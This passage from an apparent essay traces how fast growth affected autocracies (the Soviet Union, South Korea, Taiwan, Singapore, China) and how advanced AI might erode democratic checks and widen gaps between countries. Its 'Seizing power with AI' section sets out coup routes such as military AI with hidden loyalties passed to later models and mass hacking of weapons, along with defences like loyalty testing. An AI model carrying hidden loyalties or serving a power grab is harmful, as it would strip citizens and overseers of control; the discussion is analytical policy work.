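| | Years of fast growth | Growth of output, % a year | Who governed | Political outcome | Freedom House score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1928–1940 | about 5 | Communist Party, under Stalin until 1953 | Contested elections in 1989, break-up in 1991 | 12 (Russia) |
| South Korea | 1963–1987 | about 9 | Park Chung-hee 1961–1979, Chun Doo-hwan 1980–1988 | Free presidential election in 1987 | 81 |
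| Taiwan | 1960–1987 | about 9 | Kuomintang, under martial law 1949–1987 | Full parliamentary elections in 1992, presidential in 1996 | 94 |
| Singapore | 1965–1990 | about 9 | People's Action Party since 1959 | Same party in power | 48 |
| China | 1978–2018 | about 9.5 | Communist Party since 1949 | Same party in power, presidential term limits removed in 2018 | 9 |

The Soviet growth rate is calculated from Maddison's estimates, which are much lower than the official Soviet figures. The other rates are rounded and are based on each country's own statistics. The scores come from the 2025 report of Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties.

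#### The Soviet Union

Stalin defeated his last major rivals in the party by 1929, just as the first five-year plan began directing resources to steel, coal and machinery. The state took over the farms and seized grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machines. Several million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. The urban population more than doubled between the censuses of 1926 and 1939. Olson and Huntington thought this kind of upheaval was dangerous for governments.

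Stalin's power grew instead. Almost every employer was part of the state, so the people who gained from industry owed their jobs to the government and had no property they could use to oppose it. Police checks on residence and work made it difficult to organize outside the party. In 1937 and 1938 the secret police shot about 680,000 people. The victims included most of the Central Committee elected in 1934, and younger engineers and officials took their posts. Unlike the purges in Burke's data, this purge followed some of the fastest growth of the decade.

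The Soviet system lasted long after growth had slowed. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that central planning could manage standard industrial production but not the decentralized experiments that the computer industry needed. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985, after years of slow growth and the deaths of three elderly leaders in under three years. He allowed contested elections in 1989. This fits the view that stagnation and a change of leader open the way to reform, but Gorbachev chose to loosen control, and another leader might have kept it.

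#### South Korea

General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961 and directed cheap credit to companies that met export targets. He won three presidential elections, then ended direct elections in 1972. In October 1979, with the economy slowing and protests spreading in the port of Busan, the head of his intelligence agency shot him dead. Output fell in 1980 and the country had a new leader, but another general, Chun Doo-hwan, took over. In May 1980 his soldiers crushed an uprising in the city of Gwangju, killing about 200 people by official counts and possibly many more.

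Chun gave way seven years later, when the economy was growing by more than 10% a year. Students led the protests, and there were several times as many of them as in 1970, partly because Chun had increased university admissions. In January 1987 police tortured a student to death, and in April Chun broke off talks about restoring direct presidential elections. When he named his successor in June, office workers, shopkeepers and church groups joined the students in the streets, which made it much harder for the government to dismiss the protesters as radicals.

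On 19 June 1987 the American ambassador delivered a letter from President Reagan urging Chun not to use force. Chun, who had been preparing to send in troops, cancelled the order. The United States had accepted his rule after Gwangju, but by 1987 South Korea was richer and less likely to turn to communism, and Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games the next year. Some of Chun's officers were also reluctant to repeat Gwangju, so it is hard to know how much the letter mattered. On 29 June Chun's chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, accepted direct elections.

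Industrial workers mostly acted after this concession, holding more than 3,000 strikes that summer, many in the shipyards and car plants that the government had concentrated in a few southern cities. Union membership almost doubled by 1989. The strikes made it harder for the government to go back on the election, though they did not produce it. Roh won in December with 37% of the vote because the two main opposition leaders ran against each other.

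#### Taiwan

Taiwan's change was slower and came more from the top. The Kuomintang, which had fled mainland China in 1949, governed under martial law. President Chiang Ching-kuo tolerated an illegal opposition party in September 1986 and ended martial law in July 1987, six months before he died. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, held the first full parliamentary elections in 1992. The Kuomintang won the first direct presidential election in 1996 and did not lose the presidency until 2000.

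Workers had less influence than in South Korea because most worked in small family firms and the party controlled the unions. The opposition drew on the middle class that growth had created, including small-business owners who gave money and lawyers who had defended dissidents in court. Many came from families who had lived on the island before 1949 and whom the mainlanders had largely kept out of high office. Students became important in March 1990, when thousands occupied a square in Taipei and Lee promised them a timetable for reform.

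The United States withdrew diplomatic recognition from Taiwan in 1979 but kept selling it weapons, so Taiwan's government needed supporters in Congress. It lost some of them after gangsters working for its military intelligence murdered a Taiwanese-American writer in California in 1984. Chiang chose an American newspaper, the Washington Post, to announce that he would lift martial law.

#### Singapore

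Singapore became richer than South Korea or Taiwan without a change of ruling party. The People's Action Party holds regular elections and counts the votes honestly. It has also detained opponents without trial, sued them for defamation and kept close control of the press. Most citizens live in flats that the state built and sold to them. Lee Kuan Yew stepped down as prime minister in 1990, and none of his three successors has opened up the system much, which counts against the idea that a rich autocracy becomes democratic once its leader leaves. In the 2025 election the party won 66% of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats.

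#### China

China's protests of 1989 followed a decade of fast growth and came when prices were rising by almost a fifth a year. Many Chinese feared that inflation would eat up their gains, and students wanted a freer press and an end to corruption. The army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, in Beijing. Afterward, the party sped up market reform and let private businessmen become members, but allowed no organized opposition.

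In 2007 Friedman thought China would probably move towards democracy if its growth continued. Income per head had been rising by 7% a year for a quarter of a century. Growth continued, and by Maddison's estimates China was about as rich in 2008 as South Korea had been in 1987. But in March 2018 the national legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the president's limit of two five-year terms, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023.

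According to official figures, the Chinese economy grew by 5% in 2025 and output per head reached about 100,000 yuan, or $14,000 at market exchange rates. Because prices are lower in China, that buys about as much as $28,000 would in the United States. Xi has gained personal power while growth was slowing, unlike Stalin, who gained it while growth was speeding up. Frey thinks this concentration of power will slow growth further. Officials now steer credit and licences to politically reliable companies, and provinces have less freedom to try out their own policies.

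### What separates the cases

The speed of growth cannot explain why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies, because Singapore and China grew just as fast without becoming democracies. Fast-growing countries differed in who controlled the gains and whether the government needed foreign support. Stalin's state owned almost everything, and the Chinese party kept the largest banks and a final say over private firms. South Korea had large private companies and, by 1987, independent churches and universities that could shelter a protest movement. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for defence, while neither China nor the Soviet Union relied on a foreign protector.

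The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong point out that the rulers of South Korea and Taiwan also had good reason to expect to win free elections, because decades of growth had given them a record to run on. This helps explain why both governments conceded during a boom. Their argument is similar to Acemoglu and Robinson's, that landed elites could accept new technology if they did not expect to lose power. But China's party has a strong record too, and it took the Soviet collapse as a warning against conceding. The five countries differ in several ways, and five cases are too few to show which difference was decisive.

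A somewhat larger group of countries gives more support to the idea that slumps help bring about democracy. *What Happens to Economic Growth When High-Growth Autocracies Become Democracies* (2016) identifies thirteen autocracies that have become democracies since 1960, during or just after a period of fast growth. Eight did so when the economy was weak. In Indonesia, President Suharto resigned in 1998 after 32 years in power, when a financial crisis ended three decades of growth of about 7% a year. South Korea and Taiwan were among the five that changed while the economy was strong, and their growth held up afterwards. However, the list includes only autocracies that became democracies, so it cannot show how often a boom or a slump left the government in place.

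### Dictators who did not deliver growth

Any list of fast-growing dictatorships is also a misleading sample, because a ruler who lost power three years into a boom never became known for decades of growth. Famous examples such as Park's South Korea may therefore make growth look more protective of rulers than it is. They also make dictators look better at producing growth, because people remember Lee Kuan Yew and forget the many who presided over stagnation.

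Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects*, estimated how much faster or slower each of 133 countries grew under each ruler between 1858 and 2010. Even if dictators had no influence on the economy, two or three out of 100 would seem to have raised growth under a test that luck alone passes one time in forty. Rizio and Skali found about as many successful autocrats as chance would produce, but significantly more harmful ones than chance would produce. Growth did not change much when the successful autocrats took office, so most of them had inherited an economy that was already growing. Growth did fall when the harmful ones took over.

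Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997, belongs in the second group. Income per head fell by more than half while he was in power, and he amassed a fortune of about $5 billion. By Burke's estimates, slow growth should have shortened his rule, but he lasted 32 years, as long as Suharto, by buying off or jailing his rivals.

Autocracies may also find it harder to keep growing. *Political Institutions and Output Collapses*, which covers 123 developing countries from 1971 to 2016, finds that growth was more likely to continue in democracies and collapses in output were more likely to deepen in autocracies. Autocrats therefore run a greater risk of a slump that can bring them down, even if growth has protected them until then.

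## What advanced AI would change inside countries

Growth has helped many rulers keep power, but until now they have needed other people to produce it. Much of the dispersal of power since 1760 depended on that need. Car workers in Flint won union recognition because General Motors could not run its plants without them, and British soldiers won votes after the state had conscripted them. Other gains depended less on rulers' need for people's work. Party rivalry shaped the British reforms of 1867 and 1884, and women in their twenties won the vote in 1928 without threatening anyone. Full automation would remove that need, and it is unclear whether elections, courts and taxes could keep power dispersed without it.

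### Democracy between the factory and full automation

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2021 that democracy may suit only the period between industrialization and full automation. He noted that states were usually dictatorships for about five thousand years and that democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Such a recent trend can reverse, as the spread of democracy in ancient Greece did.

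He then applied Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites resist democracy less when they have less to fear from voters, or more to fear from revolt. Industry gave elites less to fear from voters. A landlord's fields will still grow crops after voters divide the estate, but dividing a car factory would probably ruin it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial employers also gained from tax-funded schools, because they needed educated workers. Industry also gave elites more to fear from revolt, as people crowded into cities, governments armed conscripts, and long supply chains made unrest expensive.

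Garfinkel expects full automation to undo most of this. Nobody could gain anything by striking or refusing conscription, and machines could suppress protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because most people might live on welfare payments and could vote to tax investment income without interrupting production. Schools would no longer raise anybody's profits. He estimates about a four in five chance that, if states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies, but he warns that nobody can be confident about such a forecast.

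The historical record supports Garfinkel less than it first seems to. Ahmed and Stasavage found that rulers in many early societies governed jointly with councils, so power-sharing existed before industrialization. No rich democracy has ever stopped needing its workers, so the record offers no direct precedent for that situation. Garfinkel's argument therefore rests mainly on the theory, and he accepts that the theory fails to explain many historical cases.

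A later review, *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel 2026), covers more of the research. It collects explanations of why democracies arose and why they lasted, then considers what large-scale automation would do to each.

| Explanation | Expected effect of automation |
|---|---|
| Development reduced inequality, so elites feared redistribution less | Growth continues, but inequality probably rises |
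| Rulers needed mass armies | They need fewer soldiers |
| Employers needed educated workers | They probably need fewer |
| Democracies innovate more (researchers dispute this) | The advantage shrinks if AI does the research |
| Democracies win more of their wars | Loyal, motivated soldiers matter less |
| Democracies process information better | AI helps central governments to catch up |

Von Knebel thinks the last advantage is the most likely to disappear, since Soviet planners failed partly because they could not handle enough information. But Frey also attributes the Soviet failure to a lack of independent firms trying out new ideas, and faster data processing would not create such firms.

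He doubts that fear of revolt drove democratization, because countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test, because the evidence from the Swing riots does not involve gun ownership. He also focuses on transitions that rulers led or helped along and leaves out revolutions, which makes fear of revolt look less important than it may have been.

### Strikes

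A strike hurts an employer only if the work stops. The power loom removed what little bargaining power the handloom weavers had. Under full automation, an employer could replace any striker immediately for less than the striker's wage.

Partial automation could have the opposite effect for a while. If machines did nine tenths of the work in a port, the few people who did the rest could shut it down by striking. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes a recent strike by American dockworkers, who failed to win a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries but won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts in 2023, after striking for nearly five months.

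People might keep their jobs and still lose this power. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and separates "bottleneck" work, which growth requires, from "supplementary" work, which it does not. As computing power expands, firms automate all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Much of today's work may be supplementary, according to Fortune (2026), because it is not important enough to be worth replacing. If the remaining workers went on strike, their customers would miss them, but the economy would keep growing.

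### Taxes

Governments now get much of their money from people's work. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. This could change as machines take over work and output grows, for example, if a government collects 35% of wages and 20% of income from capital.

| | Now | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 500 |
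| Wages | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 140 | 500 |
| Tax on wages | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Tax on capital | 8 | 28 | 100 |
| Total revenue | 29 | 49 | 100 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 72% | 43% | 0% |

The government's revenue more than triples, and none of it depends on people's work any longer. Kings had to call assemblies when they could not raise money without their subjects' help, but this government would not need that help if it could tax capital effectively. If it collected only 5% of capital income, full automation would leave it with revenue of 25, less than it had at the start. Dorrell cites Acemoglu's estimate that American taxes add about 25% to the cost of employing people but only about 5% to the cost of software and equipment.

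### Soldiers and officials

Governments extended the vote partly in return for military service, and autonomous weapons would make that bargain unnecessary. Soldiers also limit rulers because they can refuse orders, and the risk that they would do so may have helped persuade Chun to back down in South Korea in 1987. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a government cannot do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its police and soldiers, because those recruits might overthrow it or stand aside while others did.

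Rulers with automated forces would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on crowds that include their relatives. Von Knebel notes that autonomous weapons might also spread to groups outside government. Rulers would then still have reason to fear their citizens, but terrorists could buy the same weapons.

Civil servants can delay an order, interpret it narrowly or tell a journalist about it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find AI attractive partly because, if they can control it, it will not take bribes, build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience. Ministers might also rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. Human officials have been an unreliable check on abuses of power. In 1942, for example, the Census Bureau helped the army locate Japanese Americans. Still, a ruler who wanted to abuse power had to find enough people willing to help.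 *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, proposes training AI systems to follow the law, which could preserve some of that check.

### Fear of revolt

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich share power because the poor can sometimes win a revolution. If the poor could never win, the rich would have no reason to offer them the vote or even a temporary payment. AI could make revolutions impossible to win by helping police identify organizers before a crowd gathers.

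David Yang and co-authors found that surveillance reduces protest in China and that protest leads the state to invest more in advanced technology. The former central banker Paul Tucker, who cites this research in Engelsberg Ideas' *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power*, sees it as a reversal. For about three centuries, he argues, new technology mostly made it easier to resist rulers, since firearms spread widely and factories gathered workers who could organize. The Chinese findings show that surveillance can help an established dictatorship, but not that it would turn a democracy into one.

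### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people lose control even though nobody plans it and every AI system does roughly what its owner asks. They distinguish two ways people keep governments and economies serving human interests. One is explicit, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The other is implicit, in that firms and states look after people because they need them to function. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of national income has long gone to workers. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the implicit kind because we have never seen an economy without it.

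They expect competition to erode both. A company whose managers review every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. Countries face similar pressure from military rivals. Companies that profit from AI then spend some of their gains on lobbying, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process. In the milder outcome, people live well, perhaps on dividends or state payments, but have little say over what the economy produces. In the extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

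The historical part of this argument relies on the idea that states treated people better because they needed them. Kulveit and colleagues give mass schooling as an example, citing Paglayan's research. But Paglayan found that governments often built schools to make the poor obedient after a revolt. Rulers who no longer feared revolt would also lose that reason to teach children, so her findings support the worry that states would treat people worse once they stopped needing them, though they make schooling look less like a benefit that people bargained for.

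Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account treats the public as onlookers. He cites the Luddites and Swing rioters as evidence that people resist technologies that threaten them, and he expects more organized resistance this time because AI threatens skilled professionals. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock, while the Chinese government controls both the technology and public debate more tightly.

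The Luddites are a poor precedent for successful resistance, since Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime and the machines spread anyway. The Swing riots had more effect, but they worked by influencing people who could already vote. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the transition, when protesters would still have jobs to leave and votes that politicians need, and weaker for the period after people have nothing left to withhold.

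### The comparison with oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a related danger the "intelligence curse". They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people pay taxes, produce profits and can remove rulers. A government that lived on income from AI would resemble a rentier state, with little reason to pay for schools or roads. They suggest watching where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out, which gives oil states some reason to train their people for other work.

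But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships that each earned a little over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

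Eibl and Hertog argue that some oil-rich rulers are generous because they face a serious threat of revolt. Better surveillance could remove that threat, which makes the comparison between oil and AI more worrying for dictatorships. The comparison is more reassuring for democracies, since there is little sign that oil turns them into dictatorships. But no oil state has replaced its soldiers, police and civil servants with machines, so Norway's success with its oil money does not show that voters would keep control after full automation.

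### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in 2025 that a small group, such as a head of state and a few allies or the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize power, perhaps well before full automation. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working. Those people may refuse, especially if they expect others to refuse too.

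80,000 Hours describes several ways around this problem. A government could train military AI to obey the head of state rather than the law. A company could build hidden loyalties into systems it sells to the army, and those systems might pass the loyalties on to the next generation of AI. An attacker with much better hacking tools could take over or disable many weapons at once. Plotters might need to control only part of the army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units stayed in their barracks.

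The best reason to doubt that advanced AI would lead to coups is that mature democracies almost never have them. But those democracies have had human armies, and coups may be rare because it is hard to persuade thousands of people to break the law together. Would-be dictators would also have reason to hesitate if they were unsure their AI systems would obey them.

Countries can prepare for such a coup more easily than for a gradual loss of influence. 80,000 Hours suggests testing AI systems for hidden loyalties, protecting whistleblowers and giving legislators and auditors access to the best models. Most powerful people would lose from somebody else's coup, so many have reason to support these measures.

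### When people would still earn wages

All these arguments assume that machines will leave people with little valuable work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine when that would happen. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In their model, machines over time become able to do tasks that need more computing. The economy needs every kind of task and cannot easily make up for a shortage of one with more of another.

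Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, people can supply 40 units of work, and a unit of machine work is as good as a unit of human work on any task machines can do.

| Tasks machines can do | Machine work available | Machine work per automated task | Human work per remaining task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 60 | 12 | 8 | People are scarce, so wages are high |
| 7 of 10 | 60 | 8.6 | 13.3 | People are plentiful, so some compete directly with machines |
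| 7 of 10 | 120 | 17.1 | 13.3 | People are scarce again, so wages recover |
| 10 of 10 | any amount | – | – | People earn no more than a machine doing the same work |

In the second row, people crowd into the three remaining tasks until some are better off doing what machines already do. Wages then fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work, even though machines cannot do everything. In the third row, investment has doubled the number of machines, and firms need more people for the work that machines cannot do. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, which resembles Allen's explanation of stagnant wages in early industrial Britain.

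Long-run wages depend on how many very hard tasks exist. If there are enough of them, with no upper limit to their difficulty, wages can rise forever. If tasks become rare too quickly as difficulty rises, wages eventually collapse. If there is a hardest task that people do, machines will eventually be able to do it, and wages will collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. They also simulate a case in which AI quickly takes over many office jobs, and wages collapse and then recover because a long tail of harder tasks remains.

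The main historical reason for optimism is that people have always found new kinds of work after new inventions. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs usually recombine old abilities. Someone who writes instructions for an AI system, for example, has to decide what she wants, read the answer and judge whether it is good enough. If machines had mastered all those abilities, they could do the new job too.

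Restrepo expects wages to settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Workers would not necessarily be poor, but their share of national income would fall towards zero as output grew.

Laws could reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even if machines could do all work. Reserving such jobs might also preserve some political checks, because a human judge can rule against the government. Slowing automation would help workers too, but the lost output would grow over time.

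### Voting for a share in advance

Rich democracies rarely collapse, so their citizens may have time to protect themselves. Whether this holds with advanced AI depends on why wealth protects democracy. If it does so because the losers of an election still live well, as Przeworski and Limongi thought, the protection could continue after AI replaced human labour, as long as most people had good incomes. If rich democracies have instead survived because their governments needed educated workers and willing taxpayers, the protection would end when AI took over those workers' jobs. Every rich democracy so far has needed its workers, so their survival doesn't show which explanation is right.

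Von Knebel cites research that found economic development makes democratic decline less likely to begin but does not protect a democracy once decline has begun. In the same research, only about a fifth of democracies that began to decline avoided breakdown.

Voters could act while politicians still need them. *Token Taxes* recommends that governments tax the use of AI, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. AI companies could not credibly commit to supporting everyone after full automation, because nothing would oblige them to keep the promise. But a tax set by voters would last for as long as voters could defend it. Each person's share of the revenue would also have to be large enough to live on, unlike the bonds that Japan gave its poorer samurai.

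Voters would also have to act quickly. British governments took 47 years to raise the top tax on estates from 8% to 65%. If full automation took five years, as in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, Britain might hold only one general election in that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the past century's events compressed into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. It recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many users before change speeds up.

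Taxes on capital are harder to collect if capital can leave the country. Dorrell cites economists at the International Monetary Fund who modelled a 15% tax on capital income in Britain. In their model, inequality fell, but households lost more than twice as much income in total as the tax raised. Von Knebel, drawing on Boix, argues that the same mobility is good for democracy, because elites who can move their money have less to fear from voters. He says this is one reason why countries that depend on oil reserves, which cannot be moved, tend to remain autocratic.

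Citizens of an AI-dependent country could therefore face a trade-off. If data centres were as hard to move as oil wells, voters could tax them heavily, but the owners would have more reason to oppose elections. If AI companies could easily relocate, the owners might tolerate elections because voters could take less from them.

### Cheap advice for citizens

AI might also make citizens more powerful. Few people have time to attend planning meetings or read draft regulations. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes AI agents that know a person's views and speak for her at local hearings, and later perhaps in state and national lawmaking. Voters would then rely less on elected representatives, who may not share their priorities. In a chapter of the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Nardelli and colleagues similarly suggest that communities could use shared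 AI systems to set goals, evaluate results and guide decisions. In another chapter, Pitt and colleagues warn that large technology platforms are already taking power away from citizens.

Mann's history of writing offers some support, because simple alphabets eventually helped traders and priests as well as kings. The comparison holds only if ordinary people can get good AI on fair terms. Unlike an alphabet, which nobody owns, an AI belongs to a company that can withdraw access, charge more or change the advice it gives. 80,000 Hours worries that people might come to depend on AI advisers slightly biased towards the companies that built them, and that only a few organizations would have the best systems.

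### Whether growth would make sharing cheap

In the tax example, people earned 60 in wages before automation. Under full automation, the government could pay them the same 60 every year and still have 40 left for everything else, compared with 29 before, without raising any tax rate. Owners of capital would keep 400, ten times their original pre-tax income. This is a strong argument against the idea that elites would strongly resist redistribution, because they could share a great deal and still be much richer.

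Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that AI might create great abundance and unprecedented freedom, but focuses on the less likely case in which it concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. 80,000 Hours adds that a ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture opponents, but finds this only mildly reassuring, because people would depend on that ruler's goodwill.

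British history suggests that growth alone does not make governments share wealth, since large welfare spending came only after most adults could vote. Full automation would make sharing far cheaper than it was for the Victorians, but somebody would still have to make the owners share.

### What had changed by late 2026

AI was still far from full automation by the end of 2026, even inside the companies that build it. OpenAI says its coding agents can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). By mid-August, the company's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of agent work for every human workday.

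These figures show that progress is rapid and that people remain essential. An agent that relies on well-defined tasks needs somebody to define them, and a researcher who directs several agents may be worth more to the company than before. This is closer to the top rows of the Korinek and Suh example than to the bottom row. The figures come from a company with unusually skilled staff and cheap access to its own models, so the wider economy may be well behind.

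National statistics do not yet show a clear effect of AI. The labour share in American business, excluding farms, was about 54% in figures published in January 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But most of the decline since 2000 came before AI chatbots became popular in late 2022, so AI cannot explain much of it. American unemployment was still below 5% at the start of 2026.

Resistance was easier to see. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting the data it learns from, and strikes by unions in the creative industries. He accepts that these protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, but thinks they may grow if anger about jobs combines with other grievances, such as surveillance.

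These protests support his view that the public will not just watch. Local campaigns against data centres, over electricity bills, water use and air pollution, also suggest a kind of bargaining power that does not depend on having a job, because AI needs land, water and electricity, and local people can sometimes refuse to provide them. But a company that fails to build in one town can try another, just as oil tankers could avoid a port that strikers had closed. People angry about their electricity bills may also vote differently from each other on who should own or control AI.

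## What advanced AI would change between countries and companies

Where companies build data centres, and who owns them, may affect the balance of power between countries as well as within them. In the nineteenth century the industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, but Britain soon lost its lead among them because its techniques spread. Some researchers think AI could open a wider and longer-lasting gap.

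### Why a lead could widen

If two economies grow by the same percentage every year, each keeps the same share of their combined output. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that full automation could change this. Today a country that produces more can buy more machines, but it cannot quickly add workers. If machines could do nearly all the work, the country could spend its extra output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would speed up as output rose.

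Davidson (2021) suggests in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth sped up in the past for a similar reason. For most of the past 10,000 years, extra output fed a larger population, so labour grew along with capital and technology. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and income per head in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

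In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, which gives

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k measures how strongly output speeds up growth. Suppose that a leader starts with an output of 60 and a follower with 40, and that k is 1/6000. The leader's growth rate is then 1% a year at first, and the follower's is 0.67%.

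| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower reaches an output of 100 in year 90, fifty years after the leader. It is always fifty years behind, but the gap in output between them widens as growth speeds up.

Under the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite in year 100, which is impossible. Shortages of energy, land or materials would slow growth earlier, so the final gap depends on how fast growth becomes before the slowdown. Davidson calculates that an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output doubled every two years, the same 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as large as its rival.

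### How large the leader would have to be

Countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so Davidson thinks the model applies to trading blocs rather than single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it started at 25 in the example and the rest of the world traded as a bloc of 75, the American share would fall to about 6% by year 70. A country that cut itself off could still pull ahead only if it already produced more than half of world output.

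Davidson thinks an early lead in AI could take the United States past that point, using the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output as a guide. The United States already produces a quarter of world output, so its share cannot grow eightfold. He instead multiplies the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 8/11, or about 73% (he gives 72%). The same calculation for China, which produces about a fifth of world output, takes the ratio from 1:4 to 8:4, a share of two thirds.

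Britain took four centuries to achieve that rise. If the American ratio grew only as much as Britain's did between 1760 and 1870, by Maddison's figures, the United States would produce between 38% and 53% of world output. Only the top of that range is more than half, so AI would have to do more for the United States than steam did for Britain for the country to pass half on its own. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

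### Suppliers and copiers

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leading country would keep its share of world output and grow fast enough to recover soon. The threat of ending trade might be enough to win it a favourable trade deal.

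This assumes that everybody loses the same proportion of their output. If the leader produced 55% of world output, and its output fell to a third while everyone else's fell to half, its share would drop to 45% and it would start to fall behind. The result would depend on who controlled the supplies that were hardest to replace.

Davidson finds another objection more convincing, that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to invent each new technology, while its rivals can take apart its products, hire its staff or train their own AI on its AI's answers. They can also learn from its announcements. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing.

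American AI companies also have good reason to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Such a company could earn a great deal by helping a German manufacturer build robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firm might keep most of the gain, and the German government could tax it. To keep Germany from gaining, the American government would have to forbid sales that also made Americans richer.

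Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its technology during the Industrial Revolution. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill that used Arkwright's machines, left for America in 1789 and was soon running a cotton mill in Rhode Island.

An online critic of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that copying might be too slow to matter. If AI made progress a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress, and engineers in other countries would still take months to work out how a new product was made. Davidson answered that those engineers would have AI too. The critic replied that their AI would be six months old and therefore far weaker. Davidson accepted that a country might win this way, but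 thought a company like ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with a rival.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports so that they outgrow authoritarian countries. A country with a temporary lead might also make it permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

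He deliberately leaves out war, which is a large omission. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if AI spread gradually, as industrial technology did, other states could roughly keep up with the leader's armed forces. If AI promised one state a decisive military advantage, its rivals would have a reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it gained that advantage. They add that whoever controlled such a system would gain enormous power at home.

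### A government that wants the lead

In January 2026 the White House published the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). "Great Divergence" is the historians' name for the period when the industrializing countries pulled away from the rest, and the Council, which advises the president, considers whether AI could cause a second one. It does not give a firm answer. It leaves aside AI that could do everything people do, which is the case Davidson has in mind, and mostly compares countries on present figures:

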